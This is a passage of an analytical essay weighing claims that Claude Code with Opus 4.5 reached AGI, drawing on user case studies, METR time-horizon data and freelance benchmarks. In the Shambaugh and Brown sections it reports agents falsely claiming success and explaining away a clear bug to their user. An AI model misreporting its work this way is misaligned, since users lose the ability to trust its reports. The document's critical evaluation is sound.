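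Even if the model got no hints, Dogan also needed her experience to judge its design. She could tell that the design was right because her team had spent the last 12 months, in her words, "validating different options". A prototype can run well with five agents and fail with five thousand, and an engineer who hadn't seen that happen might have accepted a bad design. Dogan seems to agree. She advised sceptics to try coding agents in a field they know well, where they can judge the result, and wrote that it takes years to learn which patterns will last.

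Other engineers had the same experience. Gene Sobolev, who replied to her, had rebuilt a three-year project in a couple of hours, but he said this was possible only because he had spent three years on it. Wolff's *Engineering at AI Speed* describes a similar shift in Anthropic's Claude Code team, where the bottleneck moved from writing code to deciding on the architecture.

The prototype is good evidence that Claude Code writes code quickly. It is weaker evidence of autonomy, since Dogan set the goal and judged the result, and doesn't report how often she stepped in during the hour. It is very weak evidence of generality, because software for coordinating AI agents is close to the work that coding agents are made for. Under OpenAI's definition, the prototype may even count slightly against the claim, because much of her team's paid work that year was testing designs and trying to reach agreement,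 and the agent did neither.

Still, Dogan's opinion of the tool deserves some weight. She works for a competitor, and she said that in 2023 she had thought coding agents this good were five years away. She also said the quality surprised her because she got some good recommendations without going into depth about design choices in her prompt.

### Matplotlib issue 209

Outsiders can't compare Dogan's prototype with Google's internal versions, but anyone can check Shambaugh's bug fix. The bug was in Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it more than a billion times a year, according to Shambaugh's account of the fix, *Fifteen Years in Fifty Minutes*, on The Shamblog. Issue 209 on the project's public list was a complaint that 3D scatter plots don't work on logarithmic scales.

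On a logarithmic axis, each equal step multiplies the value by the same amount, so 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are evenly spaced. On such an axis from 1 to 10,000, a point at 100 is halfway along. On an ordinary axis covering the same range, it would be about 1% of the way along, almost on top of the point at 1. Scientists routinely use logarithmic axes for data that covers such a wide range.

To draw a flat chart of this kind, the software takes the logarithm of each coordinate and then places the point. A 3D chart also needs projection, which calculates where a point in space should appear on the flat screen. The logarithm has to come before the projection, because each projected position depends on a mixture of the point's three coordinates, and taking the logarithm of that mixture distorts the picture.

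A user ran into the problem as early as December 2009, reporting errors when trying to make an axis logarithmic. Reinier replied on a mailing list with another command that "should work fine". Paul later noticed that the 3D code formatted z values with the function meant for the y axis (*In mplot3d, how is format_zdata supposed to work*). The person who answered had been hitting related problems while trying to get logarithmic scales to work.

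In *plotting mplot3d axes3d xyz surface plot with log scale*, Mark had data covering about nine orders of magnitude and asked for a proper solution. According to the replies, one command stopped with an error. Another made the axis labels logarithmic but left the points where they were, which is arguably worse because the chart looks fine but is wrong. The usual workaround was to take the logarithms by hand, plot them on an ordinary axis and then rewrite the labels. In 2020 the Matplotlib developer Thomas Caswell was still telling users, in *Logarithmic scale in 3D surface*, that this was a "very long standing limitation".

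Shambaugh says the bug lasted so long partly because fixing it required expert knowledge of both the library's 3D code and its code for scales, and he knew only the 3D code well. The fix might also require changes in dozens of places across twenty thousand lines, and the existing behaviour was poorly documented. A programmer who had got half the places right would see little sign of progress on the screen. He had once spent a full day on the problem, concluded that he needed at least another week, and put it aside for years.

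The bug was open for fifteen years, but nobody spent nearly that long working on it. The workaround was a nuisance but took only a few lines of code. Comparing Claude Code with Shambaugh's own efforts means comparing it with one day of work by someone unusually well placed to solve the problem.

### Fifty minutes and a few hours more

Shambaugh gave the bug to Claude Code with Opus 4.5 on 16 January, on a whim. In his experience, earlier models working unsupervised were as likely to wreck a project as to help, and Opus 4.5 was the first he could leave alone with a problem. He told it what he knew and what needed doing, and had it make a plan. He already knew that the logarithm belonged between the data and the projection, so the agent probably started with the right general idea.

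After 20 minutes the agent reported it had fixed the bug, but it hadn't. Shambaugh looked at the chart, told the agent the rendering was messed up, and suggested that some transformations were still missing. The agent worked for another 10 minutes, and the chart was still wrong, though he could see progress. After four or five rounds like this, the chart was right.

The fix needed changes in about a dozen places. The important discovery was in the code for scales, several steps away from the 3D code. When a user made an axis logarithmic, the scale code automatically applied its own transformation, designed for flat charts. If the agent had only added the missing logarithm before the projection, the scale code would have stretched the picture a second time, in the wrong direction, so the agent had to override it. Shambaugh thinks this would have taken him ages to find. His hint didn't help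 much either, because he had told the agent to look for missing transformations and this one was superfluous.

The agent therefore found the cause fairly autonomously, but it needed help to tell whether it had finished. It reported success when the chart was visibly wrong, a habit Ball had also complained of, probably because it had no test to run on its result. Matplotlib has automatic tests that compare a new chart with a stored picture of the correct one, but no correct picture would have existed for a feature that had never worked. Shambaugh checked the result himself by looking at the screen. This took very little expertise, and his messages to the agent were short, so a model with better vision could probably have done without him in these rounds.

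The work after that depended more on Shambaugh. He spent the next few hours debugging, cleaning up and reorganising the code, partly by hand and partly with more specific prompts, before it was good enough to submit to the project. If "a few hours" means three, the whole job took about four hours, compared with his estimate of at least a 40-hour week. That is roughly ten times faster, while counting only the first 50 minutes would make it nearly fifty times faster. The tenfold figure better measures what he gained, and it's still very large for a problem in his own specialty.

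Matplotlib (2026) included the fix in version 3.11.0, released on 11 June, with a note that it resolves "a long-standing issue". The new version supports logarithmic and several other scales on all three axes of every kind of 3D chart, not just the scatter plots in the original complaint. The fix had to meet a much higher standard than Dogan's toy version, because Matplotlib is a widely used library with other maintainers. It was a small part of the release, which by Matplotlib's count resolved 284 issues and had 246 authors.

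### Why Shambaugh calls it AGI

Shambaugh published his account in June, a few days after the release. It also circulated as *AGI Happened on January 16, 2026*, under his username, scottshambaugh. He calls it AGI because, in less than an hour, AI solved a problem he couldn't easily solve, in a field where he was "credibly the world's expert". He calls this "intelligence by any metric that matters".

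He then asks whether the models are *generally* intelligent, and says that for him they have already passed the threshold. He gives less support for this part, saying that he can delegate more and more of his work, that developers all over the world have similar experiences, and that the models are moving from coding into other fields. He writes that others might withhold the label until AI can load a dishwasher, win an art contest or solve a landmark 80-year-old mathematical problem.

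Beating an expert at one problem doesn't meet any of the stricter definitions of AGI. On the scale by Morris and colleagues, the fix would count as very high performance on a narrow task, like Anthropic's hiring exam. A pocket calculator also beats the world's experts at some problems, though Shambaugh could reply that it does only what its makers planned, while nobody at Anthropic designed Opus 4.5 to fix Matplotlib's axes. This is true, and it shows that the model is flexible across software problems. The claim that it can do "most cognitive tasks" would still need evidence from outside software.

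He could make a better argument from how the agent succeeded. The bug survived partly because few people knew both halves of the code. A model can read both, and this one had probably seen much of this popular library in training. Many problems in other fields may also need someone who knows two specialties, and a system with expert knowledge of nearly all specialties would have a breadth that no person has. But this bug needed two specialties within one Python library, so it is only a small example of that breadth.

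Shambaugh also wrote that even in June the models, including the newer Claude Fable 5, were "still dramatically lacking". He said they need steering, make things up often enough that people must check their facts, and write worse prose than they did a year earlier. On Gary Marcus's view that AGI must be about as reliable and resourceful as a person, these weaknesses would be reasons to deny that the models are AGI. Shambaugh evidently sets a lower standard for reliability and gives more weight to the hardest thing a system can do.

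The date in the title, 16 January, is when Shambaugh gave Opus 4.5 this bug. The model had been available since November and did not change that day. When he wrote about the bug five months later, he had used stronger models and was delegating more work to them "by the day". That experience supports his general claim about AI in mid-2026, but his only specific evidence about Opus 4.5 is this bug.

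## Users who tested the claim, and what was measured

Dogan had advised sceptics to try a coding agent in a field they know well. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who spent his six-year PhD making poker bots, tried this over the same holidays and was less satisfied than she was. Thane Ruthenis and Andrej Karpathy also described in detail what went wrong when they used the agents that winter. All three picked their own projects, so we can't tell from their reports how often an agent would succeed at work that someone else picked. Measuring that success rate takes a fixed set of tasks, and researchers had run Opus 4.5 on at least two such sets.

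### Noam Brown's poker solver

Brown had Claude Code and OpenAI's agent, Codex, each write a solver for the river, the last betting round in Texas hold'em poker. A solver calculates how often a player should bet, call or fold with each possible hand so that no opponent can take advantage. Brown published the Codex version and made the Claude Code version for comparison. He works for OpenAI, but he criticised both.

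He said that the agents let him work much faster but that he couldn't fully trust them. When they ran into a bug, he said, they often dismissed it as unimportant and occasionally tried to convince him that nothing was wrong. In his main example, he did a quick check by asking Claude Code for the expected value, or average result over all possible hands, of always folding when the player has $100 in the pot. Claude Code reported that its algorithm gave -$93. The correct answer is exactly -$100, because a player who folds loses the money already in the pot, whatever cards anyone holds.

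Brown said this was strange, hoping the agent would realise there was a bug. The agent replied that $93 was close to $100, so the result was probably fine. But this calculation involves no luck, so a $7 gap means the program is averaging wrongly. The agent's answer would be sensible for an estimate from a few hundred random deals, where luck shifts the average.

The bug involved blockers, the poker term for cards that one player can't have because the other player has them. A simple version of the bug gives almost the same number. With five cards on the table, 47 remain, and they make 1,081 two-card hands. Once one player holds two of those cards, the other 45 make only 990 possible hands for the opponent. A program that adds up the losses against those 990 hands but divides by 1,081 gets -$100 × 990/1,081, or about -$91.58. Brown didn't describe the faulty code, so his bug may have worked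 differently. Any bug of this kind would also make the solver's advice unreliable, because players use blockers to decide when to bluff. A player with the ace of spades, for instance, knows that the opponent can't have the highest spade flush.

Claude Code acknowledged the problem only after Brown told it to consider blockers. He also had to work through other bugs in Codex. He managed this because he is an expert on poker solvers, and he doubted that many other people could have built this one with AI tools.

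The graphical interface frustrated Brown most. After a dozen exchanges, neither agent had made the one he asked for, though Claude Code's attempt was prettier. Brown has little experience with interfaces and acknowledged that his request may have been impossible. If so, he wrote, he would have liked the agents to tell him, and he took their failure to do this as a sign of how much they still differ from a human teammate.

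He then asked for faster versions in the programming language C++. Codex's ran six times faster than Claude Code's, even after he prompted Claude Code several times for further improvements. Brown doesn't name the Claude model, but if it was Opus 4.5, the result on this real task is surprising given the model's record score on Anthropic's hiring exam, which tests the same kind of work. Brown thought he could still write a faster version than Codex's himself.

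Finally, he asked both agents for new algorithms that would solve the river even faster. Neither found any, which didn't surprise him, since he thinks this would take a human expert several months of research. Their failure is weak evidence against AGI in the weaker senses, because the median skilled adult couldn't do it either. The -$93 answer is stronger evidence, since most adults would see the mistake once someone had explained what folding means.

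### Thane Ruthenis and his two projects

Ruthenis, who does mathematical and conceptual research, reported his experiences in comments on the forum LessWrong. His first project was a note-taking app to suit his own tastes. He tried giving Claude Code a detailed specification, an architecture and a step-by-step plan, and he also tried giving it a minimal description and leaving it in charge. Neither approach worked, and he saw "basically no change since August". He guessed that the enthusiasts were all using the agent for a narrow range of tasks, while everyone else assumed they lacked the skill and kept quiet.

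Another user disagreed, saying that Opus 4.5 was a clear improvement for work on a million-line codebase, where agents now made 80% to 90% of the code changes. It had converted about 2,000 lines of tests from one framework to another with fairly little guidance, and its predecessor had made many more errors on that job. But the user wouldn't let it work without close supervision and said it felt like a powerful tool, not an employee. Ruthenis replied that language models may be good at rewriting existing code in another form, but that turning an English description into sound new code seemed much harder.

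Eight days later he called the tool very useful but very hard to use. It answered questions about software packages and design better than any other source he had. He could trust it to write a complicated algorithm for well-specified data, or to pass a user's action through the layers of an app, but not to do both in one task. Almost every change left clutter, such as unused functions or the remains of failed fixes, and he regularly had to straighten out the code by hand. He estimated that Opus 4.5 could handle tasks of "20 minutes, maybe", compared with the four hours he had seen claimed.

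Then Ruthenis tried a project that worked, an editor for Python files that he asked for on a whim. It finds every function and class, works out which ones call which, and lets the user open several side by side, such as all the functions that call a particular one. He kept asking for more features and reporting bugs. In under six hours he had 4,300 lines of code and had never needed to look at it.

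Ruthenis didn't think he had become better at directing the agent, because he had ignored everything he had learned and given instructions the same way as at the start. So he concluded that the type of project had made the difference. He had Opus compare the two codebases, and it pointed out that the editor mostly combined existing libraries, including one for analysing Python code and another for text editing. The notes app needed its own graphics and animations, and had to keep the screen, the memory and a database consistent. Ruthenis summed up the pattern as a weakness at solving novel problems. He worried that Opus might have recognised its own code and recited a standard list of what language models are bad at, but he had some reasons to doubt this.

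Ruthenis's explanation is plausible, and Mowshowitz's own projects divided in a similar way, but two projects are a small sample, and these two also differed in another way. Ruthenis had exact requirements for the notes app but few for the editor, which he hadn't tested thoroughly. An agent that always produces something reasonable will delight a user who is open to suggestions but annoy one who wants something specific. He could have distinguished between the two explanations by writing an exact specification for the editor in advance and checking the result against it.

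Ruthenis now thought that a user's productivity could fall to 0.8 times its normal level or rise to ten times, depending on the project and hardly at all on skill. If so, both the enthusiasts and the disappointed users may have described their experience accurately. He took the success as a reason to expect AGI later, because it explained the tenfold gains others reported without the need for a hidden trick he had yet to learn.

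### Karpathy's notes of 26 January

Karpathy had moved most of his programming to agents by the time he listed their faults. In *LLM Coding Notes*, Karpathy (2026) says that in November he wrote about 80% of his code by hand with autocomplete and left 20% to agents. He says that by December the proportions had reversed and he was programming mostly in English, "a bit sheepishly".

The mistakes had changed too. The agents rarely got syntax wrong any more, and instead made the subtle conceptual errors of a hasty junior developer. Most often they made a wrong assumption for the user and carried on without checking it. Karpathy also complained that they don't manage their own confusion, ask for clarification, point out conflicting instructions, lay out tradeoffs or object when they should. Planning first helped somewhat. They also overcomplicated code, and might write a thousand lines where a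 hundred would do, then cut them down as soon as he asked whether there was a simpler way.

Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicate customers from a list, and two entries have the same name but different email addresses. A careful programmer would ask whether they are the same person. An agent with the habit Karpathy describes picks an answer without asking, deletes some of the entries and builds the rest of the program on that choice. The program runs without an error message, so the user learns of the choice only when a customer complains.

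Morris and colleagues include knowing when to ask for help among the abilities that Competent AGI requires, so this weakness counts against the claim even under a definition that favours it. However, Karpathy found it striking that agents never tire or lose heart, and he described watching one struggle with a problem for half an hour and then solve it as a moment when one feels the AGI. This persistence is valuable, but it also takes an agent further in the wrong direction when it has started from a wrong assumption.

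### What a single case can show

One success shows that the agent can do a task, but not how often it will succeed. If 1,000 people each try one project and the agent succeeds at 30% of them, 300 people have something impressive to post, and most of the other 700 post nothing. Someone who sees only the posts would conclude that the agent nearly always works.

A single failure refutes a universal claim like Kernion's, but not the claim that a system does *most* tasks as well as people, because people fail at things too. A failure that recurs in unrelated work does bear on generality. Brown's agent explained away a wrong number in a poker program, Shambaugh's said a chart was fixed when it was visibly wrong, and Ball and Karpathy had similar complaints about different projects. These cases suggest that the agents are weak at judging their own work, which would affect them in almost any profession.

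Successes from enough different fields can add up in the same way, but nearly all the successes reported that winter were pieces of software.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The figure of about four hours that Ruthenis rejected is a time horizon from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check each result. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it mainly uses estimates. The AI agent then attempts every task several times.

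Next, METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half whatever β is. METR chooses the *h* and β that best match the model's actual successes and failures.

METR published its estimate for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, just before most of the claims of AGI. The model's 50% horizon, the length of task it is estimated to complete half the time, was 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had published. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. If the success rate follows a logistic curve in the natural log of task length, these two horizons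 give a slope, β, of about 0.58 and determine the rest of the curve.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

The curve is so flat that the predicted success rate falls by only about half between a five-minute task and an eight-hour one, which is almost a hundred times as long. Ruthenis's guess of 20 minutes is closer to METR's results than he thought. He was asking what he could trust the agent with, and METR's figure for tasks it completes four times out of five is 27 minutes.

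The 80% figure is only weak evidence against the "November inflection". Willison said Opus 4.5 was the first model whose default result was generally right, which is a claim about reliability, and METR's estimate of reliability hardly moved. But METR (2026), a January note by one of the researchers behind the measure, cautions that the 80% horizon isn't independent of the 50% one, because both come from a single curve with two adjustable numbers. When a model improves on very long tasks, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can even fall.

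### The error bars and the revisions

The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A METR researcher wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval is so wide because only 14 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, which left little data to constrain the upper end. METR said at the time that it would be surprised if the true value was above 20 hours.

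METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks at the end of January, including 31 long ones, and raised its estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes. The new interval, from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes, is narrower but still wide. People had been timed on only five of the 31 long tasks; the other times are estimates. In March METR (2026) reported that it had fixed a curve-fitting mistake that made the curves too flat and so inflated the horizons of recent models. The fix lowered those horizons by up to 20%. A data table from later that month lists Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, almost exactly METR's first estimate.

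The choice of curve matters as much as that mistake did. METR found that when a model fails a few very easy tasks, the standard curve flattens considerably to fit those failures, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by as much as 35% and as much as doubled their 80% horizons. So Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes may well be too low, and its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes too high.

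The claims of AGI concern Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code, but METR normally runs models in its own simpler harness. The difference in harness seems to have mattered little, because Claude Code did not significantly improve the time horizon when METR compared the two.

### What the five hours don't mean

The figure of nearly five hours refers to how long the task takes a person, though many people took it to mean that Opus 4.5 could work by itself for that long. According to METR, an agent that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person, partly because it writes code more quickly and has to look up less. If an agent ran all night on a task that takes a person ten minutes and failed, its horizon would not increase.

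The person in the comparison is also at a disadvantage. METR gives people the same instructions as the agent and no background information, so a new hire or a freelancer could do a two-hour task in two hours. Someone who already knows the project may need much less time. Shambaugh would have been a poor choice for such a test because he knew Matplotlib's 3D code better than anyone.

A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If Opus 4.5 behaves the same way, we would expect Ruthenis's experience, in which one project fails repeatedly however he words his requests and another of similar length works at once.

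The five hours apply only to the kinds of work that METR tested. With the same method, METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, partly because the models see poorly. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its horizon for such tasks would be somewhere between three and seven minutes. Like the model's OSWorld score, so short a horizon would count against Ball's claim about what the system can do at a computer. (For making coffee in the real world, the same researcher put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about two minutes.)

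### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing OpenAI's definition of AGI. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, published it in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation, audio editing, game development and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and the files that came with it, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if a reasonable client would find its work at least as good.

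At publication the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%, which is nine projects out of 240.

METR's curve would predict a success rate of about 38% for tasks of 11.5 hours, ten times the rate on the freelance projects. The two results are compatible because they measure different work. METR's tasks are mostly programming, and a computer can check the results, while many of the freelance projects require the agent to look at a drawing or listen to a recording and judge whether it is good. METR also counts a program as a success if it passes its tests, but a client may care whether it is pleasant to use as well. In other work, METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer scores it.

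The index isn't representative of the economy, since it has a lot of design and multimedia work and little of what most offices do. It also leaves out projects that require talking to the client, and including them would probably have made the agents' results worse. Even so, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at *most* economically valuable work, and it would be hard to find a fair sample of jobs that raised the 3.75% result above 50%. Ball's December claim seems wrong on this evidence. His later phrase "something close to digital AGI" doesn't fit the evidence well either, because freelancers deliver all of these projects as computer files.

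### How fast developers feel and how fast they are

Many of the claims rested on people's sense of how much faster they had become. One developer, Jeffrey Emanuel, felt he alone was outproducing companies with more than 1,000 developers. METR had already shown in 2025 that this sense can be badly wrong.

In that trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

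A reply to Ruthenis on LessWrong describes one way this can happen. The user waits one to ten minutes while the agent works, often without knowing how long it will take. That is too short to start anything serious but long enough to forget what they were doing, so they make shallower decisions for the rest of the day. Waiting also feels easier than writing code, so people may think the work took less time than it did.

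The trial took place in early 2025, mostly with an editor called Cursor and Claude models two generations older than Opus 4.5, so its results can't show how useful Opus 4.5 is. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero speedup.

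METR didn't trust these numbers, partly because some developers refused to join rather than do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. These were presumably the tasks where AI would help most, so the results probably understate the speedup. Task times had also become hard to measure when a developer had several agents working on different things at once. METR thought it likely that developers were gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but it couldn't say how much, and it began redesigning the experiment.

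The refusals show that programmers had come to value the tools highly, but not that the tools made them faster. Karpathy wrote in his January notes that he wasn't sure how to measure his speedup, because the main effect was that he did more. He wrote programs that wouldn't have been worth his time before and worked on code he had previously lacked the knowledge to touch. A trial that times a list of tasks with and without AI misses this, since many of those programs would never have been on the list. Ball's dozens of educational games are another example. They benefit him, though that doesn't establish how much they are worth.

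### The measures in late 2026

METR's tasks soon became too easy, and by May 2026 it was warning that it couldn't reliably use them to measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about eight times the horizon of Opus 4.5, though the tasks have changed too much for an exact comparison.

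Statisticians and amateurs have also reanalysed the older data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans barely changes the estimated speed of progress, but that a systematic error in those times could move any single horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about two to eleven hours. The trend over several years is therefore much more reliable than the number people quoted in December 2025.

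*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) offers some support for the enthusiasts. Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 without the model improving much, but growing from 30 minutes to five hours takes a great deal of improvement. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, already had a horizon of about an hour, so all of the progress from there to Opus 4.5 was in the range where difficulty rises with length.

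The November update also tested judgement, which was the weak point in Brown's and Karpathy's reports. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that companies train models by reinforcement learning, which has a model make many attempts and strengthens whatever succeeded. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt, and less well where success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, said the result didn't surprise him. If models with roughly eight times the horizon of Opus 4.5 still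 lack this kind of judgement, Opus 4.5 almost certainly lacked it too.

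## Essays arguing that generality already counts as AGI

Most people who called Claude Code AGI over the holidays did so in a sentence or two. In January and February 2026, a novelist, a venture capital firm, four academics and a writer on LessWrong published fuller arguments. They say that a system can be AGI while failing at many things people do easily, provided it is general enough. If they are right, Opus 4.5's poor results on freelance projects don't rule out its being AGI. The essays are not all about the same system, and only the venture capital firm's relies on what Claude Code could do that winter.

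### The word "general"

The novelist Robin Sloan, who also programs, has worked with this kind of AI since 2016. On 4 January, *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (Sloan, 2026) proposed reading the term plainly. Each landmark system before language models could do only one thing. AlphaGo played Go, and AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins. Language models were also trained for a single purpose, predicting text, but they turned out to do a vast range of other things, which surprised even their makers. If "general" marks that difference, language models are clearly general.

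Sloan's argument is about language models as a whole, and he mentions neither Claude Code nor Opus 4.5. He would date AGI to 2020, when OpenAI researchers published the GPT-3 paper. He says they showed it outperforming models trained for specific tasks across a wide range of language tasks. The results were more mixed, as GPT-3 beat the specialised models on some tasks and trailed well behind them on others. Sloan imagines showing those researchers in 2020 a laptop connected to the models of 2026, and is sure they would call what they saw AGI.

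They might, but they would be judging a demonstration. Several of them later founded Anthropic and have used such models for years, so their current opinion should count for more than an imagined first reaction. Sloan notices that people in the industry seem reluctant to declare AGI and offers two explanations. They may be nervous because it feels as if more should have changed, or their reluctance may be strategic, since a goal that is always just ahead justifies a bit more money and electricity.

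Sloan therefore recommends declaring AGI on the industry's behalf, as a "strategic countermove". He would credit the companies with a historic achievement and then ask them what happens now. He compares AI with the personal computer, whose promoters made similar promises in the 1970s and 1980s. Nearly everyone got a computer and a connection to a global network, but no utopia followed. This appealing idea probably would not reduce the hype, because investors are paying for what a future system will do, and a company that has to stop promising AGI can promise superintelligence instead.

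Sloan's experience working at Twitter is relevant to Jackson Kernion's claim. Nearly all of Twitter's staff used the product heavily, yet they poorly understood how other people used it and kept failing to make it understandable to newcomers. He concludes that people should be cautious when AI companies' employees boast about how much they use their own models, and that ordinary users are entitled to judge for themselves.

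Sloan concedes that the models can't operate in the physical world and that they also fail at many purely symbolic tasks. He distinguishes their "immediate generality", the ability to make a decent start on almost anything at once, from the "eventual generality" of a diligent human, who may start badly but will succeed in the end. His example is the researcher François Chollet's puzzles that nobody has seen before, which people solve in minutes but the models of early 2026 struggled with. Sloan replies, borrowing from Chollet's own 2019 paper, that generality doesn't require universality. He adds a half-joking rule, Robin's Razor, that anyone who finds themselves distinguishing between kinds of generality is already looking at AGI.

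The rule is too simple, because immediate and eventual generality have very different consequences. Immediate generality makes a good assistant. Employers mostly pay for eventual generality, since a new employee may be of little use in the first week but indispensable after a year.

Chollet's puzzles have since become a good measure of the gap. In March, his ARC Prize Foundation published an interactive version, which *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes as a set of novel turn-based environments that an agent must explore to work out the goal. Leading models at first scored about 1%, according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it needed fewer actions than the median human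 tester on 96% of the levels. The weakness Sloan conceded was therefore real in January but had largely gone within eight months.

### Figuring things out

Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI* came out later in January. The venture capitalists say that, as investors, they lack the authority to propose a technical definition, so they give a functional one: "AGI is the ability to figure things out." They think this takes knowledge, reasoning over that knowledge, and the ability to try something, see that it failed and try again. Language models got the knowledge from their initial training, which produced ChatGPT in 2022. Reasoning came with OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024. The third ability, they write, arrived "in the last few weeks with Claude Code and other coding agents".

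This essay depends on Claude Code in roughly the form that Kernion and Dean Ball were praising, although it doesn't name Opus 4.5. In its main example, a start-up founder asks an agent to find a candidate to represent the company to software developers, someone technical enough for senior engineers to respect but happy to spend time on Twitter. The agent searches LinkedIn and gets hundreds of profiles, but job titles don't show who is good. It looks for conference talks on YouTube instead, finds more than 50 speakers, and narrows them to about a dozen with a real following on Twitter. It then looks for those who have been posting less, since they may be losing interest in their jobs, and gets three names. One has just started a new job and another runs a company that has just raised money. The agent drafts an email to the third, finishing the whole task in 31 minutes.

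The example shows clearly what Sequoia means, but it is weak evidence. The essay doesn't identify the founder or the agent, or report whether the woman replied. Unlike a coding agent with a failing test, the recruiting agent gets no error message if it picks the wrong person or if the best candidate was among the hundreds it discarded. It can produce a name, but only the founder can find out whether that person is the right choice.

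Sequoia is also inconsistent about how long agents can work. Early in the essay, it says agents can now work autonomously for hours and fix their own mistakes, as generally intelligent people do. Near the end, it says today's agents can probably work reliably for about 30 minutes, which is close to Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Assuming a doubling every seven months, Sequoia expects agents to handle a day's expert work reliably by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. The 2028 date follows from a 27-minute start, since reaching eight hours takes a little over four doublings, or about two and a half years.

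In February METR put the 50% horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at around 14.5 hours, as The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 23, 2026* (2026) noted. Sequoia's forecast for 2028 was still open, because it was about working reliably, and a model with that horizon fails about half the time on tasks of that length.

One of Sequoia's tests for AGI is whether you can hire it. The essay lists products that "function as" workers, including Harvey's agents as law firm associates and Juicebox as a recruiter, but gives no evidence that any of them does the whole job. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, sets a much harder hiring test. He reads OpenAI's definition as requiring that you would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job, and says that AI clearly hasn't reached this. Both tests are reasonable, but a product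 that a company buys to help its existing recruiter can pass Sequoia's.

Sequoia has a large financial interest in the answer, because it has invested in Harvey and Juicebox and profits if founders build companies around agents and customers buy from them. The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* describes how its leaders courted an AI chip start-up they wanted to fund. The essay ends by urging founders to "saddle up". This interest explains why the essay defines AGI by what a product can do for a buyer, though it doesn't make the definition wrong. To its credit, the essay admits that agents invent facts, lose context and sometimes pursue the wrong course with confidence. Noam Brown was among those who read a draft.

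### Minimum viable AGI

On 20 February Gordon Seidoh Worley, who has followed discussions of AGI for 25 years, posted a more cautious version of the claim on LessWrong. Worley (2026), in *AGI is Here*, relies on Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3, which both came out on 5 February. He says that in 2018 he would probably have expected an AGI to be:

1. able to think, including reasoning of a new kind
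2. able to plan, including for actions nobody had envisioned before
3. able to achieve goals, including intermediate goals that it sets itself
4. flexible enough to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do

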